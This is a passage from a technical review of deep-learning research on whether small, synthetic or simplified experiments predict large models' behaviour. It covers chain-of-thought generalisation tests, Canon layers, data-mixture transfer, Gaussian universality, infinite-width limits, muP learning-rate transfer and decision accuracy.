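Zhao and colleagues support their interpretation with a theorem. Suppose that the loss on any example lies between 0 and B. Let Δ be the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected test loss is then at most

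training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ)/2n),

where n is the number of training examples. The theorem guarantees a low test loss when Δ is small but does not predict a high one when Δ is large. In the experiments with new combinations or lengths, the training and test puzzles never overlap, so Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the highest possible loss. A program that carried out every instruction perfectly would satisfy the same inequality. The proof of the last term also treats the model as fixed before anyone draws the n examples, which is not true of a model trained on them.

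### Whether the conclusion extends to large models

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Sean Goedecke finds it interesting to train a toy model on something like reasoning, but doubts that this one supports broad conclusions about reasoning models. Goedecke estimated that the model had about 600,000 weights, roughly nine times as many as the default model has, and doubted that the results would hold for models with 1, 10 or 100 billion. Goedecke also argues that models before late 2024 were not capable enough for this kind of reasoning at all.

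A second objection is that the puzzles require computation rather than reasoning. Each instruction has exactly one correct result, so the model never has to choose between approaches or switch when one is failing. Reasoning models often make such switches, using words such as "wait" when they do. Goedecke adds that this kind of reasoning needs human language, which the puzzles lack. Goedecke also objects that the paper never compares the models with people, who also reason worse outside their own field.

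The comparison with people affects whether "mirage" is a fair word, but not the measurements. The point about language is also debatable, because an experiment doesn't need to use English to test whether written steps generalise. The lack of any choice in the puzzles is a more serious problem, because it leaves out a large part of what reasoning models do.

Zhao and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026, and its latest version answers much of the objection about size. They trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights from scratch. Larger models did better on puzzles close to the training data but failed in the same way on more distant ones. They also fine-tuned two existing language models, with these percentages of fully correct responses:

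| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations from training | 100 | 100 |
| New combination of known instructions | 8.52 | 0.01 |
| One instruction instead of two | 0 | 0 |
| Three instructions instead of two | 0 | 0.26 |
| 5% noise in the question | 32.3 | 9.96 |
| 30% noise in the question | 1.09 | 0.22 |

Increasing size alone therefore does not fix the failure, at least up to 14 billion weights. But the experiment measures how a model generalises from narrow fine-tuning, which is not how people normally use one. Before fine-tuning, the two models gave random answers, as expected if they had no prior knowledge of F1 and F2. They then trained for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, about 3 million in total, all in the same rigid format. A more direct test of their reasoning would explain the two operations in plain language and let the models write out their reasoning freely on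 new combinations.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the general claim is harder to test on commercial models, because outsiders do not know the training data and so cannot measure how far a new problem lies from it. Still, by late 2026 AI models had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. No training set contained those proofs, so the models cannot have been limited to chains of reasoning they had already seen. Each proof may combine familiar steps in a new order, but the DataAlchemy models could not do even that.

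### Five tasks for comparing architectures

Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) makes nearly the opposite choices. Its models must solve each problem without writing intermediate steps, because written steps would break a hard problem into easy ones and hide differences between architectures. The tests also stay within the lengths used in training, because Allen-Zhu considers performance on longer inputs too sensitive to random seeds and the order of the training data to support a comparison.

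There are five tasks:

- **Depo** tests depth of reasoning. The input lists links such as A→C, C→B and B→A in random order, and the question asks where a given number of steps leads. Two steps from A lead to B. The hardest versions have up to 375 items or 16 steps.
- **Brevo** tests breadth. The input lists which items depend on which others, and the model has to name everything that one item depends on, directly or indirectly, in a valid order.
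- **Capo** measures how many bits of information about invented people a model stores per weight, after seeing each biography 100 times.
- **Mano** tests calculation with memorised facts. The model evaluates nested arithmetic modulo 23, such as (5 × 6) + (9 − 2), which is 37 and so gives 14.
- **Lano** tests structure. The model generates strings that follow a formal grammar, in which a few neighbouring symbols are not enough to tell which rule applies.

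Except in Capo, which used a wider range of sizes, the models had 8 or 12 layers, and the largest was about the size of the smallest GPT-2. All architectures trained on the same data for the same number of steps, so a low score means that an architecture learned slowly, not that it could never learn the task. The Depo generator produces new links and questions each time, so a model cannot do well on Depo by memorising answers.

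### Canon layers

In a standard transformer, only attention moves information from one token to another, which is wasteful when the tokens are adjacent. Suppose a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, and the model should predict B next. The second A can attend to the first, but the first A's position holds no information about B because tokens cannot attend to later ones. The usual solution takes two attention layers. The first copies information about A into B's position, and the second uses that information to find B and retrieve it.

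A Canon layer does the copying directly. If hₜ is the list of numbers that represents the token at position t, the layer replaces it with

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃,

where each w is a list of learned weights and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. For example, suppose that one entry has the values 4, 0, 2 and 1 at four successive tokens, and that its weights w₀ to w₃ are 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Its new value at the fourth token is 1 + 0.1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2.1, and almost half of that comes from the token before. The name refers to the musical canon, in which voices repeat a melody after a delay.

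A Canon layer can go before or inside attention, and before or inside the block that processes each token separately. Using all four positions adds less than half a per cent to the number of weights in a small model. In a simple recall test with sequences of 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed a width of at least 128, but with a Canon layer a width of 16 was enough.

Canon layers helped on all five tasks. On one version of Depo, a transformer scored close to zero at four steps without them and above 50% at eight steps with them. On another version, each link took up 10 to 14 tokens, while a Canon layer can combine only four. The plain transformer failed completely, but the one with Canon layers reached high accuracy at 16 steps, so the layers do more than pass a single token to its neighbour. The gains on Brevo were smaller. With 110 items, the largest model's accuracy rose from 53%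 to 65%.

Allen-Zhu also compared transformers with linear models. In a transformer, each new token attends to all earlier ones, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. A linear model compresses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. Gated linear attention (GLA) lets the memory fade a little and then adds the new value to it. Gated DeltaNet first reads what the memory returns for the same key and writes only a correction. If the memory returns 3, the new value is 5 and nothing fades, GLA ends with 8, while Gated DeltaNet ends with 5 if it makes the full correction. Mamba2, another popular linear model, uses a different update.

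With Canon layers, GLA improved from one step to four on Depo, overtook Mamba2 and came close to Gated DeltaNet. This suggested that the other two models' more elaborate memories had mostly been helping to combine neighbouring tokens. When all models had Canon layers, transformers still reasoned two to four times deeper than linear models, though linear models stored about 40% more knowledge.

### Why ordinary pretraining hides the differences

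Academic researchers often compare architectures by training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. When Allen-Zhu did this, most of the differences disappeared. Canon layers clearly helped only some weak designs, such as transformers with no information about token order.

One reason is noise from the random seed, which alone could move a benchmark score by two to four percentage points, as much as the differences researchers hope to find. If scores had a standard deviation of one point between seeds, each design would need eight runs for a true gain of one point to be two standard errors above zero.

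Some tests are too hard to separate the architectures. Allen-Zhu gave the models three people's birth years, followed by statements that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked when one of the second three was born. Answering takes two steps, and every model did no better than guessing, so the test cannot show which architecture would be better at tasks that need eight.

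Web text also contains few examples that require several steps of reasoning, and a model can lower its average loss by learning facts and common phrases instead. Depo contains only multi-step examples, including easy ones, so a small model learns multi-step reasoning early enough for differences between architectures to show.

### Sixty-four larger runs

If this explanation is right, some of the missing differences should appear with more training. For Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, and some of the smallest models on 2 trillion. The text came from Nemotron-CC, a web collection that Nvidia had filtered and partly rewritten with language models. A single run at 8 billion parameters cost about $100,000.

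Each configuration was trained at its two or three best learning rates, which guards against the poorly tuned baselines that had exaggerated the gains of new optimisers. These runs replaced repeated runs with different seeds, which would have needed too much compute. Models with and without Canon layers saw the same data in the same order. The linear models were also matched in the number of weights in each part and in memory size.

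The table gives the scores for transformers without and with Canon layers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem-solving. The last column shows how much less text the model with Canon layers needed to reach the plain model's final MMLU score.

| Parameters, tokens | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
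| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |

In all four settings, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher benchmark average than the best run without them. The improvement on synthetic tasks therefore carried over, but it was smaller. Canon layers let a model reason two to four times deeper on Depo, but added about one point on benchmarks that mostly test knowledge and common sense.

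The comparison does not isolate the effect of Canon layers, because the models that had them also applied the usual encoding of token positions to only a quarter of each attention head, a change that had worked well on the synthetic tasks. The original implementation of Canon layers also made each training step about 13% slower, so a 30% saving in tokens reduced training time by only about 20%. A newer implementation slows each step by only 2–3%.

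The prediction about linear models held up as well. These are their benchmark averages without and with the additional Canon layers. Allen-Zhu had modified all three designs, mainly to make them comparable:

| Parameters | GLA | Gated DeltaNet | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 56.9 → 59.7 | 58.0 → 59.4 | 58.1 → 58.1 |
| 3 billion | 63.0 → 64.2 | 63.7 → 64.2 | 62.4 → 63.6 |
| 8 billion | 67.6 → 68.0 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 67.3 → 67.2 |

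Gated DeltaNet outperformed GLA at every size without Canon layers, but with them the two were within 0.3 points of each other and their training losses were almost the same. But Canon layers did not always help. At 1.3 billion parameters, they lowered Mamba2's MMLU score from 45.4 to 43.1, and the gap persisted throughout the second half of training.

How far this counts as a prediction depends on what Allen-Zhu knew at the time. The first version of Part 4.1, from May 2025, did not include Gated DeltaNet. A revision added it, and the current text also mentions preliminary results from the larger runs, so the published record does not show whether the Gated DeltaNet results came before those from the larger runs.

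### A weakness that carried over and one that did not

On the synthetic tasks, linear models were poor at retrieving information from their input. Standard benchmarks did not show this weakness in the larger runs, where GLA and Gated DeltaNet with Canon layers scored above transformers at every size. Allen-Zhu therefore wrote a direct test, in which the model reads statements of five people's birth years, scattered through unrelated Wikipedia text, and has to give one of the years.

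With no added text, every model was right at least 99% of the time. With 500 tokens of added text, the transformers still scored at least 99.5%, but the linear models scored between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, no linear model scored above about 73%. Memory size cannot explain the linear models' drop in accuracy, because each model had far more memory than it needed to store five names and years. The common "needle in a haystack" test misses this weakness because it hides one odd sentence about a magic number in ordinary text, and a model can easily pick out that sentence as worth remembering.

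On the synthetic tasks, transformers also learned multi-step reasoning faster than linear models, but this difference did not appear in the larger runs. On the two-step question about birth years, where guessing scores 33%, nearly all models stayed within five points of chance even with no added text. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters did better, scoring about 50%, and they lost most of that advantage when the question included 500 tokens of other text.

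Allen-Zhu concludes that real pretraining is too insensitive to reveal the difference, and that synthetic tasks are better for comparing architectures. The near-chance scores do make the comparison uninformative, and the one exception favours transformers, as predicted. But because the larger runs cannot measure the difference, they cannot confirm it either. An architecture's advantage on Depo may also make little practical difference to models trained on ordinary text until they learn to take two steps.

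These results apply to models straight after pretraining. They do not show how well the same models would do if they were then trained to reason in writing, which could let them handle the two steps one at a time.

### Tasks that track progress, can be taught, or help elsewhere

Allen-Zhu advises developers to add simple multi-step examples to pretraining data from an early stage, but the 64 runs did not test this. A synthetic task that distinguishes good architectures from bad ones need not be good training material. Rubin (2026), in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, defines three properties that researchers often infer from the same falling loss curve:

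- A task is *diagnostic* if the model's loss on it tracks the overall progress of training.
- A task is *teachable* if the loss falls further when the training data include more of that task.
- A source of data *transfers* if giving it a larger share of the mixture improves results on a separate target.

To measure them, Rubin trained language models that use about 180 million weights for each token. Ordinary Python code made up 70% of every mixture. The other 30% combined three sources in different proportions: OpenCodeInstruct, a collection of programming requests and answers; 12 synthetic tasks related to programming, such as predicting the output of a tiny program or planning a path through a grid; and 15 standard tests from the research literature, such as copying a sequence or matching brackets.

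Each synthetic task appeared in nine runs, in amounts that typically varied by a factor of four. For each run, Rubin fitted a smooth curve to the task's loss, calculated how far the logarithm of the loss fell, and then fitted

fall = a + b log₂(exposure),

where exposure is the number of answer tokens from that task. With b = 0.1, for example, doubling the exposure would leave the loss about 10% lower. To rule out chance, Rubin shuffled the exposures among the nine runs 2,000 times and checked how often the shuffled data fitted as well.

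By this test, 10 of the 12 programming-related tasks were teachable but only 4 of the 15 standard ones, a total of 14 out of 27. About one task would pass by chance, and correcting for 27 tests reduces the total to eight. Some standard tasks had little chance of passing. One always has the same answer, which a model should learn almost immediately, and another has random labels, which it cannot learn. A third is parity, which is hard to learn by gradient descent when inputs are long.

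Rubin then fine-tuned every model in the same way and tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, with 20 attempts at each. The table shows what happened as OpenCodeInstruct replaced the programming-related tasks in the variable part of the data:

| OpenCodeInstruct | Programming-related tasks | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 15.9% |
| 25% | 75% | 18.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 20.7% |
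| 75% | 25% | 22.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 19.5% |

A model trained on Python code alone solved 16.5%, so the most teachable set of tasks did not help when it filled the whole 30%. A smaller amount alongside OpenCodeInstruct gave the best result. Anyone who follows Allen-Zhu's advice would therefore need to try several proportions, since even a task that models learn readily can displace more useful text.

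The differences are small in absolute terms, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. The best mixture solved 37 problems, OpenCodeInstruct alone 32, the Python baseline 27 and the programming-related tasks alone 26. OpenCodeInstruct also had an advantage because the fine-tuning used the same collection.

Comparing the two synthetic sets avoids that problem. With OpenCodeInstruct fixed at a quarter of the variable data, a model trained on twice as much data from the standard tests as from the programming-related tasks solved 33 problems, and one trained on the reverse ratio solved 31. The difference of two problems may be chance, but it gives no sign that the more teachable set transfers better.

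The clearest evidence comes from a method called ADO, which adjusts the mixture during training to favour the data predicted to lower the loss fastest. When ADO was free to change the share of each source, it cut OpenCodeInstruct to below 5% of the variable data within 5,000 steps. The resulting models scored 2.4, 4.9 and 11 points below models with fixed mixtures. In the worst case, the ADO model solved 15 problems, compared with 33 for the fixed mixture. ADO's horizon is only 1,000 steps. In two longer runs it began to raise OpenCodeInstruct's share again at around step 90,000, but the compared runs ended at step 60,000.

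## Theorems and measurements on when small or simplified systems predict large ones

Allen-Zhu checked conclusions from small models by training large ones, which few researchers can afford to do. Some theorems specify in advance when a simplified system will behave like a more complicated one. Researchers have also measured how often small experiments agree with large ones.

### Gaussian data in place of real data

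For some models, training and test error depend on the inputs only through their means and covariances (how strongly each pair of inputs varies together). This property, called Gaussian universality, lets researchers replace real inputs with draws from a Gaussian (normal) distribution that has the same means and covariances. They can often calculate the errors for such data exactly.

Squared error shows why this is plausible. If a model predicts θ·x for an output y, its average squared error is

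E[y²] − 2θ·E[yx] + θᵀE[xxᵀ]θ,

where E denotes an average over the data. For given weights θ, only averages of products of two quantities matter. Other losses depend on more than that. Suppose that one input is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and another comes from a standard normal distribution. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but their average absolute values are 1 and 0.80.

With many inputs, this difference can disappear. The prediction θ·x is then a sum of many small contributions, so by the central limit theorem it is often close to normal even if the inputs are not. Saeed and Montanari (2022) proved a theorem based on this idea in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*. If the number of examples and the number of inputs grow in proportion, extreme inputs are rare, and θ·x is approximately normal for every θ the model may use, then the lowest achievable training loss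 is the same as for Gaussian data with matching means and covariances. Test error also matches under further conditions.

Saeed and Montanari give two short examples in which universality fails:

- The inputs are independent and each is 1 or −1. The loss is zero when θ·x is 1 or −1. Putting all the weight on one input gives zero loss, but with enough Gaussian examples no choice of weights can do so.
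- Each example has a single nonzero input, equal to √p or −√p, where p is the number of inputs. Every weight must be 1/√p or −1/√p. All predictions are then exactly 1 or −1, so their average absolute value is 1. Gaussian inputs allow about 0.80 or less.

In the first example one weight dominates the sum, and in the second only one input contributes at a time, so θ·x is not approximately normal in either.

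In *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026) fitted linear models to 50 examples with 30 inputs, where each input had a distribution with two peaks. Gaussian data gave the right test error when the loss was purely squared error, although the predictions themselves were not normally distributed. When the loss also included absolute error, Gaussian data gave the wrong test error. Their general theory of such failures relies on a conjectured but unproven extension of a known theorem.

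A failure more relevant to neural networks occurs when the correct output depends on only a few directions in the data. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, studied random-feature models, networks with a random, fixed first layer and a trained last layer. Earlier work had proved that the Gaussian replacement is valid when the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d. Wen and colleagues showed that it can fail when both grow in proportion to d², predicting the wrong error for targets that depend on a few directions unless the training and test losses are both squared error.

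Two targets illustrate the problem. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, then

(x₁² − 1)/√2  and  Σ(xᵢ² − 1)/√(2d)

both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For large d the second is nearly normal, so it is positive about half the time. The first is positive only when x₁ is above 1 or below −1, which happens 32% of the time. A Gaussian model cannot represent this difference, but it matters to a classifier that has to predict the sign.

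Wen and colleagues repair the model by representing the few important directions exactly and treating everything else as Gaussian. They prove that the repaired model gives the correct training and test errors for a large class of targets. Building it requires knowing which directions matter, which is easy for a toy problem but not for photographs.

Gaussian models have predicted results on real inputs well when the features are fixed. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, used a solvable Gaussian model to reproduce how error changes with the amount of training data on a range of realistic datasets, with some features taken from trained networks. *Are Gaussian data all you need?* (2023) passed MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images through random features. The training loss followed the Gaussian prediction, but the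 labels came from a random function, not from what the images showed. *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (2023) extends the theory of test error to networks with several random layers, where again only the last layer is trained.

When the whole network learns, Gaussian data can stand in for real data only early in training. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, fitted a normal distribution to each class of CIFAR-10 and drew artificial images from it. They trained one ResNet-18 on these images and another on the real ones, from the same starting weights, and tested both on real photographs. The two networks were equally accurate for about the first 50 steps. With more realistic images from two kinds of image generator, the match lasted about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.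 This fits the earlier finding that networks use simple statistics first.

### Two kinds of infinitely wide network

Another way to simplify a network is to let its width, the number of units in each hidden layer, go to infinity. The result depends on how the output is scaled as the network grows.

A network can add up the contributions of its n hidden units and divide the total by nᵃ, with all its weights starting at a size of about 1. If training has to raise the output by about 1 and all the contributions change equally, each must change by about nᵃ/n. This is 1/√n when a = 1/2, or 0.01 for 10,000 units, and 1 when a = 1, however wide the network is.

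In the first case, each weight hardly moves, although the combined effect on the output is large. The network is then well approximated by

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the vector of starting weights and ∇f is the gradient with respect to the weights. This is linear regression with ∇f(x; θ₀) as the features, and these features never change. For squared error and small steps, the trained network has a closed form that depends on the data only through the products

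K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀),

known as the neural tangent kernel. Researchers call this regime lazy. In the second case, called the rich regime, the hidden units change substantially and learn features.

The regimes also appear in small networks. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 hidden ReLUs learned to imitate one with three. Multiplying the output by 0.1 made the hidden weights grow and gather around the three correct directions. When the multiplier was 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell.

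The lazy limit shows how an architecture determines which functions a network learns easily, and it can accurately predict the test error of linearised networks. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to linear in the weights. But the lazy limit often overstates how much data a network needs. Suppose the target is a quadratic function of one unknown direction among 1,000 inputs. A model with a fixed feature for every quadratic term has 500,500 coefficients to estimate, whereas the direction is only 1,000 numbers. Networks that learn features can exploit this, and Simon and colleagues cite proofs that such networks need fewer examples than kernel methods on targets with this sort of structure.

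What the simplified network can explain therefore depends on the choice of limit. Nanda and colleagues' transformer replaced its random embedding with waves when it learned modular addition. A lazy network keeps its embedding almost unchanged, so it cannot model how those waves form. The very wide diffusion models of Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues show when copying starts, but not where the edges and objects in new images come from.

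Depth raises a similar problem. In a network whose layers each add to a running total, dividing each layer's contribution by the depth gives a different limit from dividing it by the square root of the depth. Transformers scaled in these two ways converge to different solutions, and Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which limit is more important. Real networks also have widths far smaller than the number of training examples. If width goes to infinity while the dataset stays fixed, the network can fit the data perfectly, so this limit cannot explain how loss depends on model size.

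Many theorists nevertheless assume that a practical network roughly approximates an infinite one, much as a grid of points approximates a continuous surface. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has proved it or even stated it precisely. It would be false if finite size brought a general benefit that researchers could not get any other way.

### Carrying a learning rate from small models to large ones

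The maximal update parameterisation (μP) is a widely used application of the rich limit. Under the standard set-up, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so developers have to search for it again at each size. Yang and Hu derived μP by looking for rules that keep feature learning intact at infinite width. It adjusts the learning rate, starting weights and output scale according to width, so the best base learning rate stays nearly constant and developers can find it with a small model.

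*Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) used μP to transfer settings from CIFAR to ImageNet without a new search. The search on CIFAR, with a transformer of width 128, found a best learning rate of 0.0028. For a model three times as wide, μP divides the learning rate of the hidden matrices by 3, to about 0.00093, the size of their starting weights by √3, and the input to the final layer by 3. On three ImageNet models about as deep as the small one, these rules worked as well as the paper's own method. A model with a much deeper stage underfitted, probably because the steps were too large for that stage. This was a demanding test, because μP is designed for changes in width, not in depth or dataset.

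*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) gives the first proof that the best learning rate settles at a nonzero value as width grows, but only for deep linear networks. This does not guarantee that a small model predicts the best learning rate for a large one, because the rate might settle only at enormous widths. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) studies how quickly it settles, and notes that longer training is harder to analyse because the objective at infinite width itself changes with the number of steps.

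Experiments suggest that μP's practical success depends on details outside the original theory, such as weight decay. AdamW usually multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. In a model eight times as wide, μP cuts η by a factor of eight, which also weakens the decay. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) found that in LLaMA-style language models, learning rates transferred well only when the decay did not depend on η. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research finding that without such an adjustment, the benefit of μP appears mainly early in training.

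*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) compared 16 combinations of the differences between μP and the standard set-up. The difference that mattered most was μP's much higher learning rate for the embedding layer. Raising that rate in the standard set-up was enough to nearly match μP's transfer. The theory thus led researchers to a useful rule, but a simpler change to the standard set-up may give much of the same benefit.

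Training length needs a separate rule. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses μP for width and makes the learning rate proportional to 1/T^(1/3), where T is the number of steps, so a learning rate of 0.02 for 5,000 steps becomes 0.01 for 40,000. *Summer-22B* (2026), which describes a video model, reports that settings carried over from 1,000 steps to 100,000 with minimal adjustment, and from 30 million parameters to 1 billion. The cube-root rule would cut the learning rate by a factor of 4.6 over that range of steps. The two results need not conflict, because *Summer-22B* constrained the size of the model's weights, but a rule for training length that works in one set-up may not work in another.

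A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. It can also be scaled by adding experts or making them larger. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) found that adapted transfer rules worked as width, number of experts and expert size grew, with the amount of training text and the share of active experts held fixed. Later that year, *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) still described reliable transfer as an open problem for models with more than 128 small experts.

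### How often small experiments choose correctly

To predict which of two training datasets will produce the better large model, which can't be determined from a transferred learning rate, developers usually train a small model on each and choose the dataset whose model performs better. Decision accuracy measures how well this works as the share of pairs of options that the small experiment ranks in the same order as the large one, so guessing would score about 50%.

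*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on 25 different text collections, which form 300 pairs. The table shows how often models with 150 million parameters ranked a pair in the same order as models with 1 billion. The first column of results uses each benchmark's normal score, such as the share of correct answers. The second uses bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, adjusted for the answer's length.

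| Benchmark | Normal score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 59.7% | 61.7% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| Minerva MATH | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Average score over 30 benchmarks | 77.0% | 83.7% |

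On the two mathematics benchmarks, choosing by the normal score was no better than chance, because small models solve so few of these problems that their scores are mostly noise. Bits per byte can still improve when a model gets the answer wrong, so it reveals differences earlier. But the 90% for Minerva MATH is for predicting the large models' ranking in bits per byte, not in the number of problems solved.

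Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Its noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over the last few saved versions in a training run, divided by their average. Neither predicted decision accuracy well on its own, but the ratio of signal to noise did, with a correlation of 0.79. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, even though it made the test shorter.

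A correlation of 0.79 leaves more than a third of the variation between benchmarks unexplained. At 1 billion parameters, SQuAD had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than MMLU (23.8 compared with 9.8), but the small models' rankings were much less reliable on SQuAD. Reducing noise cannot help if one option is better for small models and another for large ones. Since the large models had only 1 billion parameters, the percentages may not apply to the much bigger jump to a commercial model.

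### Small models need more tuning

Badly chosen settings can also make a small experiment misleading. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, examined scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its number of parameters p and the amount of training data d. The usual form is

L = ε + A/pᵅ + B/dᵝ,

where ε is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and researchers fit all five constants to experiments. Earlier studies had found such laws unreliable for small models. Lourie and colleagues fitted one to language models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million.

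The outcome depended on how many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, were tried at each model size. With four combinations, no law was visible. With 16, the law was too noisy to estimate, with 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it predicted the larger models accurately. More combinations must be tried for small models because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore find such a combination about 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% for the larger one.

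This could also help explain why μP and similar methods succeed. If large models are less sensitive to their settings, even an imperfect rule for transferring settings will work reasonably well.

As a test, Lourie and colleagues asked where a transformer's normalisation layers should go, a question the field had already answered. These layers keep activations at a steady scale. The original design put them after each block, and researchers took nearly three years to settle on putting them before. Lourie and colleagues trained 1,151 models of the original design and 384 of the modern one, with up to 134 million parameters. The modern design gave better results at these sizes and was easier to tune.

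Beyond that range, the fitted laws predicted that the original design would eventually win if each design had its own value of ε, but that the modern design would stay ahead if both shared one value. Small errors in the data cause large errors in ε, and ε dominates the prediction for very large models. Lourie and colleagues therefore advise against choosing a design by extrapolation alone. They also knew the accepted answer beforehand, so an open question would be a stronger test.

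Their method is for comparing model designs, not datasets. It relies on evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities whenever they have the same loss, which may not be true when the data differ. *Signal and Noise* instead compares datasets by their benchmark scores, which is why its measurements are so noisy.

### Which properties of a mechanism recur

Interpretability researchers also want to know whether a mechanism found in one model exists in others. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that this question needs to be more specific, because two mechanisms can correspond in at least five ways. They may do the same job, form at the same point in training, occupy the same position in the network, connect to other parts in the same way, or have similar weights or activations.

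Trott examined attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in Pythia language models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds each. In almost every case, these heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their development over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds at the same model size and 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' position in the network was much less consistent. In the smallest model, the main head formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

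A finding about when such a head forms may therefore carry over to another Pythia model, but a finding about its exact location may not. Trott identified the heads by where they direct attention and did not test how they affect the model's predictions. That effect can change with model size, as it did for the induction heads that Yin and Steinhardt disabled.

Trott argues that general rules would still be worth looking for even if automated tools could analyse every new model separately, which may soon be possible. Researchers would still need a theory to describe how the resulting mechanisms differ and why. The theory would also save effort if it could predict which findings need checking again.

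### The argument over solvable models

Simon and colleagues see solvable models as part of an emerging theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics. Physicists learned from the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom before they could handle more complicated systems, and deep linear networks and the lazy limit could play the same role in deep learning. Simon and colleagues concede that a large gap remains. Deep linear networks are nonlinear only in their weights, and lazy networks only in their inputs. Researchers have solved several special cases that are nonlinear in both, including models of modular arithmetic, but each covers a small part of the subject and no unified account exists.

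A sceptic could argue that this gap matters more than Simon and colleagues suggest. The models may be solvable because they leave out the interaction between structured data and features that change during training. Gaussian universality breaks down when the target depends on a few special directions, and the lazy limit cannot learn such directions as features. If the abilities of large models come from this interaction, studying data structure and feature learning separately may never explain them.

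Simon and colleagues respond to the related objection that current theory covers only systems that are primitive compared with language models. They agree a full theory will take a long time, but argue that partial theories can already be useful, as μP is. They also note that very different networks often behave alike, which suggests that a simple explanation exists. They answer critics who want a theory of data instead by saying that the field needs both.

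These replies show that a solvable model can be valuable without resembling a language model in every respect. They don't fully answer the sceptic, because choosing a learning rate is much easier than predicting what a network will learn. The repaired Gaussian model of Wen and colleagues is a more direct response, since it restores the structure whose absence caused the failure, but its features are still random and fixed.

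A theory that could calculate the exponents of scaling laws in advance might change a sceptic's mind. These exponents, α and β, describe how quickly loss falls as models and datasets grow, and researchers currently find them by training many models. Simon and colleagues regard calculating them from properties of the data, architecture and optimiser as a decisive test of any theory of scaling laws. They report recent progress, but no existing theory can do this reliably in realistic settings.
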